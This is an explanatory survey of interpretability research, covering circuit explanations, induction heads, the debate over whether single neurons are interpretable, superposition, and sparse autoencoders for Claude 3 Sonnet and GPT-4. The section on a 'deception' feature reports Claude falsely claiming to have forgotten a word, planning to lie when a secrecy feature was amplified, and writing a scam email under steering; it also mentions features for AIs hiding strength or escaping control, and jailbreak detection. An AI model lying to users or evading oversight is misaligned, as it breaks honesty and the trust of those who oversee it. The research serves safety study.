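Separate teams produced the rival accounts of the rearrangement networks, but a single team can also find many incompatible explanations of one network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits inside it that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logical steps in an average of 536 ways, all consistent with their activations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of the network.

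Causal tests also supported more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues proposed two procedures for computing XOR and looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each procedure predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each procedure. Larger networks generally had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. The researchers acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to language models, which differ greatly from these toy networks. They also note that having several explanations may be acceptable if people only want to predict or control a network. It is harder to accept if the goal is to learn which procedure the network really uses.

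Retraining a model can also change its circuit. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer in the name task. They replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from a sentence with a different answer, and counted the set as sufficient if the model switched to that answer more than 90 per cent of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same design but different random starts each needed two. They also compared ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, all between 91 and 99 per cent accurate. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five heads.

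The circuit can change during training while the behaviour stays the same. In one run, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from 93 to 29 per cent, but accuracy never dropped below 94 per cent.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. When a claim about a circuit was false by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts still supported it 38 per cent of the time. He and colleagues devised a test that continues until the evidence is strong enough to limit such errors. It confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven models with up to 7.6 billion weights. So researchers can reliably establish that a small set of heads is sufficient, but they have to do so separately for each model.

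### Induction heads across models

Induction heads, which help GPT-2 small detect the repeated name, are the most widely recurring finding of this kind. An induction head is the later head in a two-head circuit that continues repeated sequences. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the score of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines induction heads by this behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, so researchers can look for them in any transformer.

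Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. They measured it by comparing the model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. They studied 34 transformers and graded their own evidence:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without neuron layers | Small models with neuron layers | Large models |
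|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlations and known mechanisms |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlations |

When researchers removed the induction heads from small models, in-context learning got much worse. For large models, they relied mainly on timing. Induction heads form during a short period early in training, and in-context learning improves sharply in the same period. This suggests that the heads cause the improvement, but something else that forms then could be responsible.

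Later experiments support the first claim better than the second. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports clear induction heads in all eight small open models it covers. Removing the strongest one impaired copying, but removing the neuron layer beside it did comparable or greater damage. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to guessing on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but still did better than chance, so it must have had another way to use the context.

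The answer also depends on the meaning of in-context learning. Many people use the term for picking up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes that ability mainly to function vector heads, which overlap little with induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares both meanings in the same models. Removing function vector heads harmed learning from examples more than removing induction heads did. The reverse was true for the measure Olsson's team had used, the improvement in prediction later in a text.

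## Whether single neurons have a meaning

The circuit that completes a name consists of attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left GPT-2 small's neuron layers unexplained. The neurons use about twice as many weights as the heads, so an account without them is far from complete. The obvious approach is to work out what each neuron responds to. For several years, most researchers doubted that this could work in a language model, because so many neurons each seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, one of the people who first argued for this view wrote that he and much of the field had misread the evidence.

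### Curves, cars and cats

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. It sorts photographs into a thousand categories, more than a hundred of which are breeds of dog. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues examined it neuron by neuron for *Zoom In* (2020).

Some of its neurons detect curves. Each responds to curved edges that face one way, and together they cover every orientation. The photographs that activated these neurons most strongly contained curves, and artificial curves activated them too. When the team rotated a curve, one neuron's activation fell as its neighbour's rose. The incoming weights also fit this account. Each neuron adds the activations of smaller line and curve detectors that lie along its arc and subtracts the activations of those that face the opposite way. When the team set the weights by hand to follow this pattern, the resulting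 neurons detected curves.

A neuron in a later layer detects cars by combining detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels from the layer before. Its weights are higher for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part, so a person can read this piece of the network almost like a description of a car.

Other neurons were harder to interpret. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The car detector's signal also seemed to spread, in the next layer, over a set of neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah's team took this as a case of superposition, in which the network used fewer neurons by representing cars with the dog neurons.

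### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks to find out when this happens. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features often occurred together, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

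The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while corners two steps apart overlap by −0.81. If $h$ is the stored point and $v_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, the network can read the feature back by measuring how far $h$ lies along $v_k$, subtracting 0.31 to cancel the overlap and setting negative results to zero:

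$$r_k = \max(0,\; h \cdot v_k - 0.31).$$

| Features present | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | $r_4$ | $r_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a single feature somewhat weakened, and two neighbouring features perfectly. But when features 1 and 3 occur together, it recovers neither and instead outputs feature 2, which is absent. Superposition is therefore useful only for features that rarely occur together. It also works better in larger spaces, where random directions overlap less. In a thousand dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03.

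Suppose the two numbers are the activations of two neurons, feature 2 is the front of a car, and feature 3 is a cat's face. The second neuron's activation is 0.95 for the car and 0.59 for the cat. Someone who looked at that neuron alone would see it respond to both cars and cats, although the two neurons together distinguish them. If language models work like this, the neuron is the wrong unit to study. Many researchers drew that conclusion and turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to find the directions.

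*Toy Models of Superposition* itself warns that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". A neuron can also look polysemantic for other reasons. One way for a network to multiply two numbers is to use the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right].$$

A neuron that tracks $x+y$ responds when either number is large. It seems to mix two unrelated things, even though the network has only two quantities to represent and enough dimensions for both.

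### The evidence from InceptionV1 again

Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He describes the long, informal essay as a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, reports that the cat and car neuron responded to a V shape common to both. If the network had stored the car signal among the dog neurons, later neurons would need to put it back together, but Cammarata finds that no later neuron reads that combination. This circuit was the only one of its kind that his team published, and the only one he ever saw.

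Cammarata blames the messy late layers of InceptionV1 on flaws in its architecture, and thinks weak tools made them look messier than they were. Designers have since found architectures that help deep layers learn better. When he retrained InceptionV1 with improvements of this kind, keeping its size and training data the same, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

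He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use superposition when they have too few neurons, individual neurons in the small versions should have responded to more unrelated things. Instead, they responded to broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several specific ones. This is probably his best evidence against superposition in InceptionV1, but it comes from an image classifier, and language models have far more to store.

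Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related uses during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would think the combination arbitrary. But people can find a chain of associations between almost any two things after the fact, so the idea would be more convincing if someone used it to predict a neuron's next use.

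### Ninety per cent of neuron poles

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that roughly 90 per cent of its neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many current models compute two weighted sums of the residual stream $x$ and multiply them:

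$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x).$$

SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for negative sums, so the first sum acts as a gate. The second sum can be positive or negative, so the activation can be too. A neuron might do one job when its activation is positive and an unrelated job when it is negative. Such a neuron would count as two poles with one job each, so the share of whole neurons with a single job could be lower than 90 per cent.

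Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on the layer, on what counts as one thing (the same idiom in two languages, for example) and on how weak an activation the auditors include. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If only strong activations count, he estimates from fairly small samples that closer to 97 per cent of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. The tools can also make a neuron seem more mixed than it is. One of them listed "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron because it checked only the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting that "boat" came next. He included a single number partly because early readers wanted one, but he advises against relying on it too heavily.

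Earlier studies found far fewer interpretable neurons. In a small one-layer model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, published the same year, counted about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. But those projects graded how well an explanation fitted a neuron, not whether the neuron has one main function, so the change from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not measure progress.

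### Testing the neurons of one model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, is more systematic. It studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its neurons belong to separate groups, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts.

The team first asked how many neurons matter at any moment. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. If the loss was originally 2 nats, the probability of the right next token would typically fall by about 6 per cent.

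So the weak activations contribute little on average, but an average can hide a serious failure. If the ablation ruined the prediction of one token in 10,000, adding 10 to its loss, the average loss would rise by only 0.001. Some rare and dangerous behaviour could therefore depend on weak activations even if removing them barely changes the average. The result also does not show that the strong activations have a meaning, because a neuron can be weakly active most of the time and still respond strongly to unrelated things.

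Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons cause a neuron's strong activations and which later neurons use them, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, one neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The team tested the descriptions in three ways:

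| Test | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A judge model uses the description to tell whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95 per cent accuracy against random text | Whether the description excludes similar text |
| A model uses the description to simulate the activation at each token | Recovers 73 per cent of the damage that a simulation could at best repair | Weak activations, and many neurons replaced at once |
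| A model writes text to activate the neuron | Activations stronger than any in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text | What else activates the neuron |

The first test is easier to pass than it sounds. Random text seldom mentions Colorado, so a vague description such as "American places" might do nearly as well as "Colorado". An accuracy of 95 per cent is also too low for finding rare events. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time whether or not it does, the judge would flag about 51 passages in every thousand, only about one of them correctly.

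The simulation test is more demanding because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token. The researchers removed a neuron, put the simulated activations in its place and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The 73 per cent is a share of what the best possible simulation could repair. If removing the neuron added 10 units of loss and the best possible simulation could repair 8, then 73 per cent would mean a repair of 5.8 units. The test also covers only strong activations and one neuron at a time. Small errors in thousands of simulated neurons could accumulate, as Gross and colleagues found when they tried to prove things about much smaller networks.

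Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells interpretability tools. *Why you should care about AI interpretability* (Bissell, 2025) presents one of them, Ember, along with a system for detecting personal information at the Japanese company Rakuten. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, in The Information, reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial stake makes checks by outsiders more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

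### More neurons in larger models

A pseudonymous account, inneratom-ai (2026), published one such check within weeks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. It allowed loss to rise by 2.9 per cent, Goodfire's figure, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

In the Gemma 3 models from Google, the share of neurons fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest. By that measure, larger models are cleaner. But the largest has about 1.3 million neurons and the smallest only about 37,000, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. It also rose in the other three families of dense models, meaning those without experts:

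| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed for each token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Listing the 286,000 neurons for a single token, one per line, would fill more than 5,000 pages. Clear neurons alone therefore won't make a large model's predictions easy to follow. This doesn't refute Cammarata's claim, since every neuron on the list could still have a clear meaning.

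The study also found that Goodfire's figure depended on which neurons the researchers counted. The Qwen model has one shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it intact. Including that expert raised the share of active neurons the model kept from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together lowered it to 12 per cent.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. If an expert receives a narrow range of tokens, its neurons will seem to respond only to that range. Sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. This may not apply to the model Goodfire tested, where the routing depends much less on what the token is.

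Researchers can explain a single behaviour with far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, showed in November 2025 that circuits built from single neurons can be small and faithful. This work appeared almost a year before Cammarata's essay, and Goodfire's paper and the 23-model study build on it.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most descriptions of neurons are based on the text that makes them fire, but what a neuron adds to the residual stream may be easier to interpret. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that fires for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output shows the connection, because it makes "John" more likely in both cases. The program is called John the Ripper. An automatic description of when the neuron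 fires doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are spread across more neurons, and the researchers usually had to change many of them before the model got a fact wrong. The neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to that fact, so a person could read how the model recalls it, though not from any single neuron.

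### Superposition in the residual stream

Even if neurons are free of superposition, other parts of the network may not be. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linsefors argues that models at or near full capacity probably use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their neurons. The stream needs compression much more. In the largest Gemma 3 model, about 1.3 million neurons have to pass information through a stream only 5,376 numbers wide.

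Linsefors also thinks that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The fourth reason is that a Goodfire method for splitting a network's weights into simpler parts produced fewer active parts in the neuron layers than there are neurons, whereas heavy superposition should produce more.

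A toy network that seemed to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons is now much weaker evidence that networks can compute more functions than they have neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's advantage over computing one function per neuron to an accidental mixing of the inputs in the training task. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

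If Linsefors is right, Cammarata's claim and the case for superposition are compatible. Researchers could interpret individual neurons directly, but they would still need other methods to find out what the residual stream contains at a given point.

Those methods usually assume that each feature is a direction, which may also be unreliable. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering direction that produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths. If directions stood for concepts, adding more of one should give more of the same behaviour. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that steered towards two different tasks when used separately, but towards an unrelated third task when added together. He searched for such directions deliberately, so the experiments show that they exist in common language models, but not that the directions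 researchers normally use behave this way.

### A label and an explanation

The essay drew a lot of praise and some sharp criticism. *Media Monitor*, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch and thinks it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on the network that adds modulo 113, finds it interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. He also thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

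In the same MIT Technology Review article, Jacob Hilton, vice-president of research at the Alignment Research Center, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. He thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

Hilton's number and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata estimates how many neuron poles have one main job. Someone could know that a neuron's job is to represent Colorado and still not know how the model decides when Colorado is relevant, or what thousands of other neurons do with the signal. Nanda's team replaced most of the neurons in the modular addition network with formulas, and the network kept its accuracy. A one-line label explains much less than those formulas do. *Returning to ARC* describes the goal of Hilton's organisation as finding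 mechanistic explanations of a network's behaviour and using them to detect and correct misalignment. A list of labels is only a start towards that goal. Cammarata says that some people have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Labels also come from text that researchers have already run through the model. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but recalls that researchers in the field first hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour nobody had yet seen. A label that fits a neuron's strongest activations on ordinary text may not predict what the neuron will do in an unusual situation.

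Neurons may be useful for safety well before anyone can fully explain them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. They generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, and the neurons helped to show how it was hidden.

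## Features extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

If the residual stream holds more features than it has numbers, researchers cannot interpret it one number at a time. Sparse autoencoders get around this by rewriting a model's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. In 2024, teams at Anthropic and OpenAI used this method to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Some features seemed to represent deception and other dangerous things, and researchers hoped to use them to detect such behaviour. In later tests, simpler methods usually detected known concepts better than sparse autoencoders did.

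### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes a list of activations $x$ and calculates how strongly each feature is present. The decoder has a fixed direction for each feature, multiplies it by that strength and adds up the results to rebuild the list. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, then

$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

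Training adjusts the directions and the other constants to reduce this loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty on active features, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every activation, making the result no easier to read than the original. The autoencoder learns the features without labels. People or other language models add labels afterwards, based on the text that activates each feature.

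Take an invented model whose activations are only two numbers long, and a dictionary of three features: San Francisco, with direction (1, 0), bridges, with direction (0.6, 0.8), and recipes, with direction (−1, 0). Suppose training has produced this encoder:

$$f_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - 0.75x_2), \quad f_2 = \max(0,\, 1.25x_2), \quad f_3 = \max(0,\, -x_1).$$

For the activation (5, 4), the encoder gives San Francisco a strength of 2, bridges 5 and recipes 0. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4). The error is 0, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is just the penalty, 0.7. Leaving out San Francisco would lower the penalty to 0.5, but the decoder would return (3, 4), raising the error to 4.

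The penalty also tends to make active features too weak. Lowering the strength of the San Francisco feature from 2 to 1.95, for example, adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so the total that training minimizes goes down. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation.

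### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) tried the method on a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. The main dictionary had 4,096 features. One of them responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature and 98 per cent of those that activate it strongly. No neuron responds to Arabic script as selectively, and the closest one responds to a mixture of languages. A rater who did not know which were features and which were neurons gave the features a median interpretability score of 12 out of 14 and the neurons a median of 0.

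It was unclear whether dictionary learning would work in a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then publicly available from Anthropic. The largest had room for about 34 million features, but 65 per cent never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any token.

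The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Greek, Russian and other languages, and on photographs of it, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. It activates more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. To test what the feature does, the team fixed it at ten times its highest normal activation while the model answered questions. Claude then identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

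Another feature activates on mistakes in computer code. It activates on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the team increased the feature's activation, Claude reported an error in a correct program. When they set it to a large negative value, Claude gave the output that a faulty program would have produced if the bug weren't there. The team had labelled these features based only on what activates them, so the matching effects are good evidence that the labels capture something the model uses.

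Some features also seem to be steps in the model's reasoning. When Claude had to name the biggest rival of Kobe Bryant's basketball team, removing the features for Bryant and the Los Angeles Lakers affected its answer most. Removing the features for California and Los Angeles had little effect, though these mattered when the question was about the capital of the state where he played. Templeton and colleagues admit that they picked a favourable example. On some other prompts, the important features only described the input or the output.

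### What a "deception" feature shows

The team also found features for security holes in code, hidden backdoors, flattery, scam emails, biological weapons, secrecy, and an AI that hides its strength while biding its time. Amplifying several of them changed Claude's behaviour. With the scam feature set to ten times its highest observed activation, Claude wrote an email asking for a million dollars, which it normally refused to do. With the secrecy feature at five times its highest activation, it planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user.

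In a small test of detecting deception, the team asked Claude to forget a word. A transformer can't do this on request, but Claude claimed that it had. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When the team raised that feature's activation, Claude repeated the word and said it could not forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

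Templeton and colleagues warn readers not to infer much from these features. A model can represent the concept of lying, or be capable of lying, without lying to anyone. Claude was trained on countless stories about betrayal and killer robots, so it would be surprising if it had no features for them. When the researchers asked Claude about itself, one active feature represented an AI that escapes human control and threatens humanity. They point out that Claude may use that feature to explain that it is harmless.

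The steering experiments leave a similar gap. They show what happens when someone forces a feature to several times its highest normal activation, and the team compares some of them to making the model do something it has learned to resist. To use a deception feature as an alarm, researchers would need to know that it activates whenever the model deceives someone, but not when the model reads a spy novel. The team had not tested this, and they write that their work does not show that any of the features are useful for safety.

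### What the dictionary leaves out

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. Only 7 per cent of the features were permanently inactive, a far smaller share than in the largest Claude dictionary. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10 per cent as much computing power.

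The same dictionary scored 98.2 per cent on an older measure, which compares the increase in loss caused by the replacement with the increase caused by setting the whole activation to zero. Suppose the normal loss is 2 and setting everything to zero raises it to 12. A loss of 2.18 after the replacement would then give a score of 98.2 per cent. But deleting the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores highly, and developers may need a great deal of extra training to lower the loss by 0.18. Bricken and colleagues also used deletion as the baseline when they reported a score of 79 per cent for their main dictionary, although they deleted only the output of the neurons.

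The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variation in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, and nobody knew what was in the remainder. Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the text. The team estimates that a dictionary would need about a billion active features to include one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. The reconstruction might still represent a concept that lacks its own feature by combining broader ones, such as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" for New York City, but a search of the labels would not find the concept.

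"Scaling Monosemanticity", the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, says that the features it found were probably orders of magnitude short of the full set, and that finding the rest with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model did. More computing power may not be enough either. Gao and colleagues could predict the error of their dictionaries much better when they assumed that some of it would remain however large the dictionary was. Some of the activations may be noise, or may have a structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture.

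### One concept, several features

A larger dictionary often divides a concept more finely. The smallest Claude dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it may be harmless, since a larger dictionary has more detail. But the number of features depends partly on the chosen dictionary size, so the features are not a fixed list of the model's concepts.

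In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a more serious problem. They asked Gemma 2, an open model from Google, for the first letters of words and looked for features that track each letter. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and activated on most such words, but not on "short", even though the model could still give that word's first letter. Another feature, which responds to "short" in its various forms, supplied the first-letter information instead.

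The penalty on active features explains why. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are separate directions at right angles, and that the word "short" contains both with strength 1. Using two features adds a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature that points halfway between them can rebuild the same activation with strength 1.41, so its penalty is only $1.41\lambda$. The word "short" always starts with S, so the combined feature is never wrong, and training lowers the penalty by keeping the general "starts with S" feature off for that word, an effect called feature absorption.

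To confirm this, Chanin and colleagues removed only the part of the "short" feature that points in the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the feature then no longer had a significant effect on the model's choice of letter. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds made by others, and changing the dictionary size or the penalty did not solve it.

Absorption matters for safety because a feature used to detect a dangerous behavior has to fire every time that behavior occurs. A general deception feature could fire on most lies but miss one familiar kind, such as insurance fraud, because that kind has its own feature. Most checks on labels test whether the label fits text that activates the feature, so they can't reveal cases where the feature should have fired but didn't. Templeton and colleagues found such misses much harder to measure.

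Labels for features, like labels for neurons, can be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic method still gave the label "stop" a high score for this feature.

### Different features from the same model

If a dictionary recovers the concepts a model uses, training it again should produce the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The dictionaries shared just 30 per cent of their features. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

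An earlier result from Bricken and colleagues had looked better. In their dictionaries from two separately trained one-layer models, the typical feature in one had a counterpart in the other with a correlation of 0.72. The two results are compatible, since two features with that correlation can still differ a lot. The older dictionaries were also much smaller and used the penalty on active features, which Paulo and Belrose found gave more stable dictionaries than keeping a fixed number of features.

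The unstable features may matter less than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. As a group, though, they described a reproducible part of the activation space. For example, two runs can find the same plane but choose different pairs of directions within it. A researcher who tries to interpret these features one at a time will therefore get different results from each run. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly concludes that dictionaries can perform alike without containing the same features.

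Some readable features also appear in networks that have learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each table of weights in their one-layer model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and would be easy to label. Such features reflect the text that goes into a network, whatever the network does with it. The team could not make much sense of the other features in the shuffled model, whereas the trained model had many that responded to broader contexts. They therefore also relied on evidence that changing a feature in the trained model altered its output as expected from its label.

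### Comparisons with simpler methods

A dictionary with all these faults could still be useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionaries help to detect requests with harmful intent, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. Some test prompts looked harmful but were not, such as those that only asked the model to repeat a harmful request in capital letters.

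Detectors built from dictionary features did worse than an ordinary probe on the new prompts. The researchers had expected them to do well, because an ordinary probe can use every number in the activations and so can easily pick up accidental patterns in the training data, while a detector built from a few meaningful features should pick up only what matters. The probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is guessing. The best single feature could not fit the training prompts. A detector with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new ones. Further training of the dictionary on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

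This was partly because the dictionary had discarded relevant information. A probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the real activations. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the dictionary also caused the rest of the problem. Harmful intent may be a loose category that doesn't correspond to a few basic concepts in any dictionary, however good. Partly because of these results, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

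In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison, with 500 concepts for each of four layers (two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models). They took the concepts from the labels of existing dictionary features, and a language model wrote examples with and without each concept. They scored detection on the same scale as the DeepMind test. For steering, another model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that constantly mentions the concept but ignores the question scores 0.

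| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

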